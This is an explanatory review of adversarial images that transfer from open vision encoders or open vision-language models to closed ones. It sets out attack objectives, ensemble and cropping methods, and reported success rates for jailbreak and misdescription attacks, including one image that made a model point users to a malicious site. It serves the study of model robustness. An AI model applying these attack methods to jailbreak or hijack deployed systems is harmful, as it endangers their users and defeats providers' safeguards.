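# Vision encoders and full open vision-language models as sources of transferable adversarial images

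## How an image attack is built on an open model and carried to a closed one

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are VLMs, as are many open models, whose weights anyone can download. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model err. The model might describe a dog as a bus or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. With an open model, the attacker can use calculus to compute how a small change in each pixel would shift the model's output, change the pixels accordingly, and repeat.

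An attacker can't do this calculation on a closed model, because its owner keeps the weights private. The attacker can still optimize the image on an open model, called the surrogate, and submit it to the closed one, called the target model. The attack transfers if the image also works on the target model. Earlier work had shown this kind of transfer between image classifiers, and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) gives that as one reason to suspect that VLMs might be vulnerable too.

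Most VLMs contain a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into feature vectors, and several popular encoders are themselves open models. Attackers therefore have a choice they did not have with classifiers. They can work on an encoder alone (an encoder-only attack) or on a complete open VLM (a full-model attack, also called end-to-end). Schaeffer's group found that images made on complete VLMs to elicit harmful answers rarely transfer, whereas Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, reached commercial models by attacking several encoders at once. Following a picture through the model helps show what could produce this difference.

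### From picture to text

The standard example is LLaVA, an open VLM with very few parts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, assembled it from two networks that already existed, the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP and the chat model Vicuna, and joined them with a single trained matrix. With f for the encoder, M for the connecting piece (the projector) and L for the language model, the whole thing is

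output = L(M(f(image)), prompt)

The encoder divides the image into square patches and produces a feature vector for each. In LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, released later the same year, the image measures 336 by 336 pixels and each patch 14 by 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The projector then maps every feature vector to the width of the language model's word embeddings. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), a 576 × 1024 array of image features goes in and a 576 × 5120 array comes out. The language model receives these 576 "visual tokens" together with the embedded words of the prompt, and it writes its answer one token at a time, with a probability for each next token that depends on the image, the prompt and the answer so far. (The visual tokens need not correspond to any word. They are just vectors in the same space.)

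Liu's group trained the first LLaVA in two stages and kept the image encoder frozen in both. They first trained only the projector, on about 595,000 captioned images, with the language model also frozen. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. The encoder inside LLaVA therefore has the same weights as a network OpenAI had already published, and an attacker can use that network to disturb LLaVA's image features without loading LLaVA.

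Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place pictures and captions in one shared vector space. Radford's team trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. A batch of N pairs allows N × N possible pairings of an image with a text, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones, using a cross-entropy loss for picking the right text for each image and the right image for each text. With their batch size of 32,768, that comes to over a billion pairings per step. The team had first trained a model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned far more slowly, so they trained CLIP to match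 whole captions to images instead.

That history explains why VLM builders keep reusing the encoder. Its features already line up with language, so a small projector can connect it to a language model. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the appeal of CLIP-trained encoders, the most common choice, to this alignment, and notes that many later VLMs moved to SigLIP, a close relative whose loss takes less compute. The encoder is also easy to swap. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired 70 encoders with each of three language models, making 210 VLMs, and kept the encoder frozen in all of them.

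Not all open models share a vision encoder, though. Of those that Zhang's group attacked, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 and BLIP-2 uses a relative, EVA-CLIP, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have their own vision network. A few recent models have no separate encoder at all. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied two of them, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, which pass pixel patches into the language model after only light processing. They changed the text that accompanied an image and compared the model's internal representations of the image using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of representations arrange the same inputs. In Gemma the score stayed near 1 through the first 12 of 48 layers, which means that the text had little effect on the image's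 representation there and that those layers behave much like an encoder. An attacker using CLIP has no matching module to target in such a model, though some of its layers may serve the same function.

### What the attacker may change, and to what end

Here x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation, the array of changes the attacker adds to it. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. The attacker looks for the δ within this budget that best achieves some objective.

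Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, describe attackers by their knowledge, their goal and the changes they can make. An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, and black-box if the attacker has at most its outputs. A transfer attack is white-box on the surrogate and black-box on the target model. Zhao's team also tried a different method, in which the attacker queries a closed model repeatedly and estimates gradients from its answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has the target model's encoder but no other part of it. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) work in this setting in *VEAttack*. Gray-box attacks are easy to confuse with full black-box transfer because both involve only an encoder, but a black-box attacker has no part of the target.

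An attack is untargeted if any error counts as success and targeted if the attacker has chosen the false content in advance. The literature on VLMs covers two kinds of goal. A description attack, which may be targeted or untargeted, makes the model misdescribe an image. An image jailbreak makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Authors usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed under their own scoring rule, and these rules vary widely. An ensemble is a set of surrogates against which the attacker optimizes a single image simultaneously, in the hope that an image that works on all of them will also work on another model.

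### Two objectives

An encoder-only attack scores the image by its features, while a full-model attack scores it by the model's text output. In the table, r is a reference vector representing the content the attacker wants, y is the correct text, ŷ is the text the attacker wants, and p is the probability that the full model L(M(f(x + δ)), prompt) assigns to token t, given the tokens before it.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
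|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only attack | maximize the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x) | maximize the similarity of f(x + δ) and r |
| Full-model attack | maximize −Σ log p(yₜ) | minimize −Σ log p(ŷₜ) |

The sums run over all tokens of the text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so −Σ log p is the text's negative log-likelihood. This is the cross-entropy loss that language models are trained to minimize. The untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct caption, while the targeted attack raises that of a sentence the attacker chooses.

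Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used the full-model objectives on OpenFlamingo, a 9-billion-parameter VLM. With a budget of 1/255, they made it write the exact sentence "Please reset your password" on about 52% of images, and with 4/255 on all of them. A longer false sentence about vaccination succeeded on only 4% of images at the smaller budget and about 84% at the larger. These are white-box results, where the surrogate and target are the same model, so they show that the objective is powerful against the model it was optimized on but do not measure transfer. Schaeffer's group extended the objective to jailbreaks by summing the loss over many pairs of harmful requests and compliant replies, and over every VLM in an ensemble, to produce a single image meant to make a model comply with many harmful requests.

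Zhao and colleagues tried two sources for the reference vector r: CLIP's text encoder, applied to the caption that the attacker wants the target model to produce, and the image encoder, applied to a picture that a text-to-image generator made from that caption. They had doubts about the first because earlier research suggested that models of this kind treat text rather like a bag of words. Either way, the objective contains no projector, language model or prompt. It also suits some goals better than others, whereas a likelihood objective can target any string. "A sports car" is easy to express as a picture or a caption, but it is much less obvious which feature vector would represent "comply with whatever the user asks".

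The "features" of CLIP's vision transformer can mean either its class token, a single vector that summarizes the whole image, or its patch tokens. LLaVA-style models use the patch tokens, but according to Mei and colleagues, several earlier attacks targeted the class token and affected the patch tokens only indirectly. They derive that a disturbance starting at the class token changes the language model's input by at most about 3/√n times as much as an equally large disturbance applied to the patches, where n is the number of patches. For n = 256, that is 3/16. Real optimization does not guarantee equal disturbances at the two starting points, but their measurements agree with the direction of the derived result. A weak result from an encoder-only attack may therefore reflect the wrong choice of features more than a limit of encoders themselves.

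### Which modules the gradient passes through

To improve δ, the attacker needs the gradient of the objective J with respect to the pixels. Name the intermediate results z = f(x + δ) for the image features and h = M(z) for the visual tokens. The chain rule then gives, for the encoder-only attack,

∂J/∂δ = ∂J/∂z · ∂z/∂δ

and for the full-model attack,

∂J/∂δ = ∂J/∂h · ∂h/∂z · ∂z/∂δ

The last factor, ∂z/∂δ, is the same in both attacks. It is the derivative of the encoder, and it determines which feature changes small pixel changes can produce. The attacks differ in the direction in which they try to move the features. In the encoder-only attack, this direction comes from a comparison of feature vectors. In the full-model attack, it comes from backpropagation through the language model (the factor ∂J/∂h) and the projector (∂h/∂z), so it depends on the weights of both, the wording of the prompt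 and the text y or ŷ. Changing any of these also changes the gradient at the pixels, even if the encoder stays the same. Both attacks keep all weights fixed and change only the image.

Computing a gradient through the encoder alone takes much less compute than computing one through the full model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has a 24-layer encoder and a 32-layer language model, but the layer counts understate the gap because the language model's layers are far wider. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) lists CLIP encoders with 0.09 to 0.63 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the language model's size. Each full-model step has to run all 576 visual tokens, the prompt and the answer through those wide layers, store the activations needed for the backward pass, and then backpropagate. Schlarmann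 and Hein capped the length of their main experiments because their compute was limited.

Zhang and colleagues timed full-model and encoder-only attacks on the same hardware. The full-model attack, which they took from Schlarmann and Hein, needed 28.4 seconds per image, and four encoder-only attacks needed between 5.6 and 10.3 seconds. However, they ran the full-model attack on BLIP-2 and the others on CLIP, so part of the difference may come from the encoders. Mei and colleagues report an eightfold saving over a full-model attack. They also mention a saving that per-image timings don't include. A full-model attack needs a prompt and a reference text, so each task requires a new image, while one encoder-only image can be used for both captioning and question answering.

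### From the surrogate's encoder to the target's answer

An encoder-only attack disturbs the surrogate's feature vector, which does not by itself produce a wrong answer in another model. Zhang and colleagues set two conditions for the attack to transfer. The image must also disturb the target model's own encoder, which may have a different patch size, architecture or training set (they call this cross-encoder transferability). The disturbance must then survive the target's projector and language model and change the text (encoder-to-model transferability). An untargeted attack succeeds if Lⱽ(Mⱽ(fⱽ(x + δ)), prompt) differs from the correct output y, where the superscript V marks the target's modules.

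One of their experiments illustrates the first condition. They attacked LLaVA with an encoder-only method, in which GPT-4o captioned each image to guide the changes, and varied only the surrogate. An attack counted as successful if another VLM judged that the resulting caption did not fit the clean image. The attack succeeded on 55.4% of images with CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP, and 19.6% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. LLaVA's projector and language model were the same throughout, so the decline must come from the mismatch between encoders. Even with a closely matched encoder, nearly half of the images produced an acceptable caption, and most of those failures presumably fall under the second condition.

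Mei and colleagues give a proof that some of the change in the features survives the projector. Suppose M is a single matrix W, as in the first LLaVA. If W maps no nonzero vector to zero, then its smallest singular value σ is above zero, and W multiplies the length of any vector by at least σ. Applying this bound to the change in each patch vector and summing the squares shows that a total change of size Δ in the features changes the visual tokens by at least σΔ.

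The guarantee does not directly apply to LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer nonlinear network. Some other VLMs use projectors that compress many patches into fewer tokens, which could discard part of the disturbance. The most important limit is that the guarantee concerns only the size of the change, and a large change need not affect the language model's output. Zhang and colleagues found that removing many randomly chosen patches damages a VLM's caption only moderately, while removing the patches most relevant to the caption does consistently more harm. A large disturbance in the background may therefore have little effect.

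A full-model image also enters the target through an unfamiliar encoder, projector and language model, but the attacker has already optimized it through a projector and language model on the surrogate. This could help or hurt transfer. It might give the image features that language models in general respond to, which would help with the second condition. Or it might fit the image to the peculiarities of one projector and one language model, and use up the budget on changes that have no effect on others.

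An attacker can optimize an image against the vision encoder f alone or against the full model, L(M(f(image)), prompt). A fair test of which image is more likely to work on a closed model gives both attacks the same starting picture, budget, target model and scoring rule. The attacks must also pursue equally difficult goals and use the same number of surrogates, equally close to the target model. Any remaining gap could come from the gradient's path through the language model, from the objective, or from how far different models agree about the same image.

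## Controlled experiments with full open models as surrogates

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and evaluated more than 40 open VLMs to find out when an image jailbreak made on one complete model works on another. They kept the attack the same and varied the models. They ran no encoder-only attack, so their results can't show whether encoders or full models make better surrogates, but they do help locate where in the target model a full-model attack fails.

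Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of several dozen VLMs that Karamcheti and colleagues (2024) assembled from interchangeable parts. Schaeffer's group used the same code to build 18 more, combining six language models with three choices of encoder: CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP and DINOv2 together. Two of these VLMs can have the same encoder and different language models, or the reverse, so researchers can test how much sharing each part helps attacks transfer.

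### Objective, pixel limits and scoring

For each surrogate or ensemble, the group optimized one universal image, meant to work whatever the user asks. They used three sets of harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The first, the standard benchmark AdvBench, is small and formulaic, and every reply begins with "Sure" and restates the request. The group adapted the second by hand from Anthropic's red-teaming data. It is the same size as AdvBench, with 416 pairs for optimization and 104 held out for testing. They generated the third with other language models. It covers 51 topics, with 48,000 pairs for optimization and 12,000 held out for testing.

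The group started from either random noise or a photograph, and the choice made no difference to the outcome. They mention no perturbation budget in describing their method, so the final image could look like anything. Any failure to transfer is therefore unlikely to be due to a limit on how much the image could change.

They scored the images in two ways. The first was the cross-entropy of the target replies, which is quick to compute but doesn't count equally harmful answers that are worded differently. For the second, they sampled answers from the VLM and had Claude 3 Opus rate each from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and also useful to someone with bad intentions), then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Gibberish gets a low rating. They also tried two specialised classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and one from the HarmBench benchmark, but dropped both because they often disagreed with the classifiers'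 verdicts. The percentages below are the rescaled Claude ratings, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so 87.5% corresponds to 4.5 out of 5.

### Thirty single surrogates and three ensembles

The group first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke its own surrogate in fewer than 500 optimization steps, and safety training of the language model made little difference to the speed. None of the images jailbroke any other VLM. This held for all three text sets and both starting images, even when the surrogate and the target shared an encoder or a language model.

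Ensembles are the usual remedy for poor transfer, and they had helped with image classifiers and with text jailbreaks. Schaeffer's group built three ensembles of eight VLMs and optimized one image on each. Each image jailbroke all eight members of its ensemble and no VLM outside it, even after the optimization had run far longer than the members required. (Niu and colleagues had earlier reported transfer from an ensemble of three, a result that Schaeffer's group suspects owes much to looser scoring.)

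The ensemble attacks were also surprisingly easy. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, and the loss settled at the same level. Each added model doesn't seem to rule out many candidate images, since that should have made the optimization harder. Apparently so many images jailbreak any given VLM that some jailbreak eight different VLMs and still have no effect on a ninth. This fits the group's conjecture that the attack has too many free pixels.

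### What a shared encoder rules out

The failures between models with the same encoder are the most informative of these results. A shared encoder automatically satisfies the first of Zhang and colleagues' two conditions for transfer, that the image must disturb the target model's encoder. Prismatic's training recipes adjust the projector and the language model but leave the encoder alone, so two VLMs built on the same encoder compute exactly the same features from the same picture (as long as they also resize it in the same way). With S for the surrogate, T for the target model and z for these common features, the experiments found that

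Lₛ(Mₛ(z), prompt) complies, but Lₜ(Mₜ(z), prompt) does not.

The inputs to the two projectors are identical, so the difference must arise in the projector, the language model or both. A mismatch between encoders may make transfer worse in other cases, but it can't be the whole cause of the failure.

This holds for all 110 combinations of a surrogate and a different target model that both use CLIP, the encoder in 11 of the 30 attacked models that Schaeffer and colleagues list. An attacker who correctly guessed the encoder of a closed VLM, and then attacked an open VLM containing it, would have gained nothing in any of them. A correct guess seems to help encoder-only attacks much more, as Zhang and colleagues found when they varied the surrogate against LLaVA. Their goal was only to make the caption wrong, though, which is much easier than getting a model to comply with harmful requests.

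We learn less from comparing VLMs that share only a language model. If two VLMs both began with Llama 2 but have different encoders, they also have different projectors, and training has changed their Llama 2 weights in different ways. Any of these differences could explain why an adversarial image made on one fails on the other.

### Models that differ in one detail of training

After finding no transfer between ordinary pairs of models, Schaeffer's group tested nearly identical ones. They took four Prismatic VLMs with the same encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14), the same language model (Vicuna) and the same random initial weights in the projector. All four were trained on the data for LLaVA-1.5. The first was trained on nothing else, two were each trained on one additional dataset, and the fourth was trained on both. The group optimized an image on the first model and tested it on the other three.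 Their scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the surrogate reached about 87.5%. The cross-entropy on the three target models fell only slightly, so their harmful answers often differed from the ones the attack was optimized to produce.

In the next experiment, the group attacked one VLM after one epoch of training (one pass through the data) and tested the resulting image on the same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. Transfer was best at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs and then faded. After three epochs the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. This difference may not be a real effect, because the group reports elsewhere in the paper that random sampling of answers alone can move scores by about ten points. The encoder did not change during training, so the changes to the projector and the language model over two more passes through the same data were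 enough to undo most of the attack.

Both experiments used a single surrogate. For the last experiment, the group pooled the nine models from these comparisons, including one with a different training schedule. They took each model in turn as the target and attacked it using one, two or all eight of the others as surrogates. When they used two, they chose the ones most similar to the target. Transfer improved as the number of surrogates grew, and with eight, the score on most targets came close to the maximum.

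The earlier ensembles also had eight members, but attacks optimized on them did not transfer to any target model. This time the surrogates resembled the target more closely, and adding more seems to help only when they do. The group admits it has no mathematical definition of "highly similar", which makes the rule hard to apply in advance. An attacker is unlikely to obtain eight siblings of a closed model that a company trained from scratch. But a product made by lightly fine-tuning an open VLM may have many public siblings, and these experiments give no reason to think it is safe.

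### The two-stage model and the projector

The exception among the nine was a VLM trained in two stages, like the original LLaVA, with the projector trained alone first. The other eight were trained in a single stage, with the projector and language model learning together. An image made on an otherwise identical one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model, and neither did an image made on all eight one-stage models. Karamcheti and colleagues had found that VLMs perform equally well with either schedule.

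Schaeffer's group points out that a first stage with a frozen language model in effect gives the projector a different starting point. The projector learns a way to translate image features into visual tokens before the language model begins to change, and the language model then adapts to that translation. In one-stage training, the two parts learn a translation together. Additional training alone doesn't explain the complete failure here, because the models with extra data also trained for longer than the surrogate and the image still partly worked on them. The group concludes that how image features enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

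The experiment does not isolate the projector, because the language models of the two twins also ended up with different weights. It also rests on one two-stage model. A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes the projector a stronger suspect. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, left the pixels alone and optimized a perturbation directly on the visual tokens, after the projector, using the same general method. These perturbations did transfer between Prismatic VLMs. The language models evidently have enough in common to react to the same disturbance of their visual tokens, and what an attacker can't easily do is find one picture that produces this disturbance through two different projectors. (The experiment is a diagnosis and not a practical attack, since nobody can insert visual tokens into a closed model.)

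Gupta's group also tested text jailbreaks on Prismatic models. They used GCG, a method that searches for a string of odd-looking text to append to a request, and optimized each string on two VLMs at a time without any image input. Success rates on the 14 other VLMs ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer tended to be stronger between VLMs with the same language model, and the choice of vision encoder hardly mattered. Text attacks, which bypass the encoder and the projector, can therefore transfer between the same Prismatic models even though image jailbreaks did not.

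### Earlier attempts with two or three models

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) saw a full-model attack fail on a new model before Schaeffer's group did. In *Image Hijacks*, they optimized images to make a VLM answer any request with one exact sentence, which told the user to download a guide from a malicious website. With a budget of 4/255, the image succeeded on 94% of unseen requests to LLaVA-13B, and with larger budgets on 99% or more. But the images never produced the sentence when transferred between LLaVA and BLIP-2, in either direction.

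They then optimized one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded on 99.8% of requests to LLaVA and 80.6% of requests to InstructBLIP, but again on none to BLIP-2. It failed there even though the group had tried several settings and reported the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2, which an attacker without access to that model could not have identified. The ensemble also appears to have included BLIP-2's type of encoder. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' overview of open VLMs, BLIP-2 comes with either CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP, and LLaVA has the first and InstructBLIP the second.

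The all-or-nothing score of 0% hides some progress. BLIP-2's loss on the target sentence fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this loss is an average per token, the typical probability of each correct token rose from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. The image moved BLIP-2 toward the target sentence, but not nearly far enough for it to write the whole sentence without a mistake.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used a more forgiving measure and found some transfer. They optimized images to raise the likelihood of 66 derogatory sentences, hoping to make the model more hostile in general. They then gave the VLM 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and counted the answers in which an automatic classifier found at least one of six kinds of toxicity. Their main results include only the most successful of four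 limits on pixel changes for each pair of models. Measured this way, toxicity increased for every pair, by 9 to 23 percentage points. Their full results are much less even. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers from the target model at three of the limits.

| Surrogate → target model | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 |
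| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 |

Only the first two rows show transfer at most of the budgets. From LLaVA to InstructBLIP, toxicity stayed at its normal level until the group removed the limit on pixel changes, when it reached 46.5%. In the other three rows, the effect is largest at the smallest budget and nearly vanishes at larger ones. An attacker who couldn't test on the target model would not know which image to use.

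MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the two models with consistent transfer, are also the most alike. Both use EVA-CLIP and a frozen copy of Vicuna (in different versions), while the LLaVA in this experiment used CLIP ViT-L/14 and Llama 2 Chat. The pattern fits what Schaeffer's group later found among near-identical models, but three VLMs are too few to separate the encoder's influence from the language model's. Toxicity is also a less demanding test than a jailbreak. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP gave toxic answers to a third of these prompts without any attack, so a small effect was enough to raise the count, and an insulting answer doesn't necessarily help anyone do harm. Schaeffer and colleagues add that Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both this attack and the one from Bailey's group, and confirmed that they transfer poorly.

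### Chameleon, a model without a projector

All the VLMs discussed so far join a separately trained encoder to an existing language model. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, which Meta trained from scratch on text and images together. Chameleon uses an image tokenizer, which Meta trained separately, in place of a CLIP-style encoder and projector. The tokenizer compresses the picture into 1,024 vectors and replaces each with an entry from a fixed vocabulary. Chameleon then processes the resulting tokens the same way it processes words.

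This replacement blocks gradients, because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. Rando's group therefore trained small networks to approximate the step smoothly and passed gradients through them. One version feeds continuous embeddings to the language model, and the other feeds it a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. The attack had no perturbation budget, since an attacker trying to jailbreak a model need not preserve the original picture. On 80 held-out harmful requests, universal images from the embedding version succeeded up to 72.5% of the time on Chameleon-7B and those from the probability version up to 53.8%, compared with 2.5% without an attack.

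The group then tried the images on two other models. None succeeded on any request to Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family. Each image succeeded on eight of the 80 requests (10.0%) to a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Llama 3, compared with seven (8.8%) with no attack.

These zeros are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, images from the embedding version stopped working even on Chameleon-7B itself when the group removed the imitation network and let the model tokenize pictures normally. Their success rate fell from 70.0% to 0% in a separate test with one image per request, so their failure on other models is unsurprising. Images from the probability version kept a success rate of 47.5% under normal tokenization, so their failure on other models is stronger evidence. Second, Chameleon-30B is an exceptionally hard target. It refused 98.8% of the requests when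 no attack was used, and GCG strings made on Chameleon-7B succeeded at most 6.3% of the time.

LLaVA-1.6 is a better comparison. One GCG string optimized on Chameleon-7B succeeded on 41.3% of requests to LLaVA-1.6, more than four times the rate of any image, but another, optimized on twice as many requests, succeeded on only 7.5%. Text jailbreaks could therefore transfer, though unreliably, from Chameleon to a very different VLM, while image jailbreaks could not.

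Chameleon also limits how much the projector can explain, because a model without a projector can't suffer from a projector mismatch in the literal sense. A broader version of the idea still applies, in which every VLM learns its own internal representation of images and a jailbreak depends on the details of that representation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models differ from each other in this way, but they did not measure this and studied only VLMs with projectors.

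### Newer open models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and work on newer ones is harder to interpret. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes the transfer of standard full-model jailbreaks as "extremely limited" and proposes a method to improve it. For comparison, the researchers optimized images on LLaVA-1.5 in the standard way, with a budget of 32/255, and tested them on several other VLMs. On one set of harmful requests, the images succeeded 61% of the time against a version of LLaVA-1.6, 84% against InstructBLIP and 53% against Idefics3, a VLM built on Llama 3. On AdvBench, the rates were 35%, 26% and 30%.

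These results don't resemble the near-total failure that Schaeffer's group found, but the two studies count success differently. Lin's group needed an average of about 45 queries per request for the 61% result, so an attack could evidently fail many times on a request before it counted as a success. With so many tries, even an image that has no effect may appear to work, because a model's answers vary and some requests get through by chance. Lin's group compares the standard attack with the improved one but gives no success rate for an unaltered picture, so the comparison can't show how much the standard images contributed. The study doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it can't count as a replication of it either.

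*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that earlier image jailbreaks transferred poorly because they overfitted the surrogate. It traces the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which Schaeffer's group used throughout, and reports much better transfer after changing the objective and the set of images the optimization can search. If so, the attack, rather than the models, caused part of the failure. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the compute to try more sophisticated attacks, and they wrote that a different way of optimizing the images might have led to significantly different findings.

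## Encoder-only attacks tested on commercial models

Full-model jailbreaks rarely worked on any model except the surrogate. Encoder-only attacks have transferred better, at least for an easier goal. In 2026 several groups used them to make commercial VLMs describe things that were not in the picture, without knowing how those models process images. Most of these attacks are targeted. The attacker alters a source picture, say of a butterfly, until an encoder's features for it resemble those of a target picture, say of a man asleep among cats. If the attack transfers, a VLM given the altered butterfly picture describes the sleeping man.

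The earliest of these attacks almost never succeed on a model such as GPT-5.4, while the latest succeed about three times in four. Both use CLIP encoders as surrogates. Most of the progress came from preventing overfitting, where an image works on one encoder because of quirks that other models don't share.

### A target caption or a target picture

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues altered photographs, with a budget of 8/255, to match either an unrelated caption or a picture generated from that caption. With one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, photographs optimized to match the caption reached a similarity of 0.57 with it, compared with 0.30 for those optimized to match the generated picture. But the generated picture itself scored only 0.31, even though it depicted what the caption described. This suggests that optimizing directly for the caption had overfitted to quirks of the encoder.

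On other models the order was reversed. The group measured how similar each target model's answer was to the chosen caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders:

| Target model | Unaltered photo | Matched to caption | Matched to picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

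Matching the picture worked better on all six models tested, including two not shown here. Most later attacks also start from a target picture. Neither version had much effect on LLaVA, perhaps partly because the objective compared whole-image vectors, while LLaVA uses patch tokens.

All of these models were open. In the same year, Dong and colleagues attacked a commercial product, Google's chatbot Bard, in *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They used several surrogates at once and varied the image's frequency content during optimization, so that the perturbation could not depend on one exact version of the picture. Neither method works well as a targeted attack on recent models. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested both on 100 pairs of pictures, with a budget of 16/255, in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source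 MLLMs*. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) On six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, every success rate was 0% or 1%.

### Random crops and several encoders

M-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, is the baseline for most current work. At each step it crops the altered picture at random, enlarges the crop and matches its features to those of the target image. Cropping shifts every pixel relative to the encoder's grid of patches, so a perturbation that works only when certain pixels fall in certain patches will fail in some steps. Over many steps, the optimization favours changes that work at many positions and scales, which should help on a model that divides the picture differently. Each crop must also resemble the target image by itself, which spreads the target's content across the picture.

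M-Attack also uses three CLIP encoders at once. Two are OpenAI's, with patches of 16 and 32 pixels, and the third is a much larger one trained on public data from LAION. With fⱼ for encoder j and xₜ for the target picture, an ensemble attack of this kind solves

minimize Σⱼ [1 − cos(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(xₜ))]

within the perturbation budget. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder lowers one term of the sum, while a change that all three encoders respond to lowers every term.

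Yuan's group tested the ensemble's effect by replacing its three encoders with a single one, CLIP ViT-B/16. M-Attack's success rate fell from 23.4% to 2.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 49.2% to 1.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. The group's own method, FRA-Attack, fell from 44.5% to 6.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the transfer therefore depended on the ensemble. Schaeffer's group had found no such benefit from attacking eight complete VLMs at once, but they were attempting jailbreaks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

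An attack can use many encoders without running all of them at every step. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders to make a universal perturbation, one pattern that disturbs any picture an attacker adds it to. Computing gradients for all 64 at each step would take a lot of computation, so the method keeps a running score of how little the pattern affects each encoder and selects a few that it affects least or that have rarely been used. Transfer to other CLIP encoders and to VLMs improved as the pool grew from 16 to 32 to 64, and the method worked even with one encoder per step. The pattern apparently benefits from the variety of encoders used over the whole optimization, whether or not they are used simultaneously.

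### Matching patches as well as the whole image

The whole-image vector leaves out much of what a VLM reads from the patches. Comparing patches position by position would be too rigid, since the target's cat may be on the left and the source's butterfly on the right. FOA-Attack, also from 2025, therefore sorts each picture's patch features into K clusters and looks for the best assignment between the two sets. Let aᵢ be the centre of cluster i in the altered picture and bⱼ the centre of cluster j in the target. The method solves an optimal transport problem,

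minimize Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the amount of cluster i that it assigns to cluster j, and every row and column of P sums to 1/K. Because of the constraint, all parts of the target need a counterpart, and the altered clusters can't all gather around the easiest one. FOA-Attack adds the resulting patch loss to the whole-image loss.

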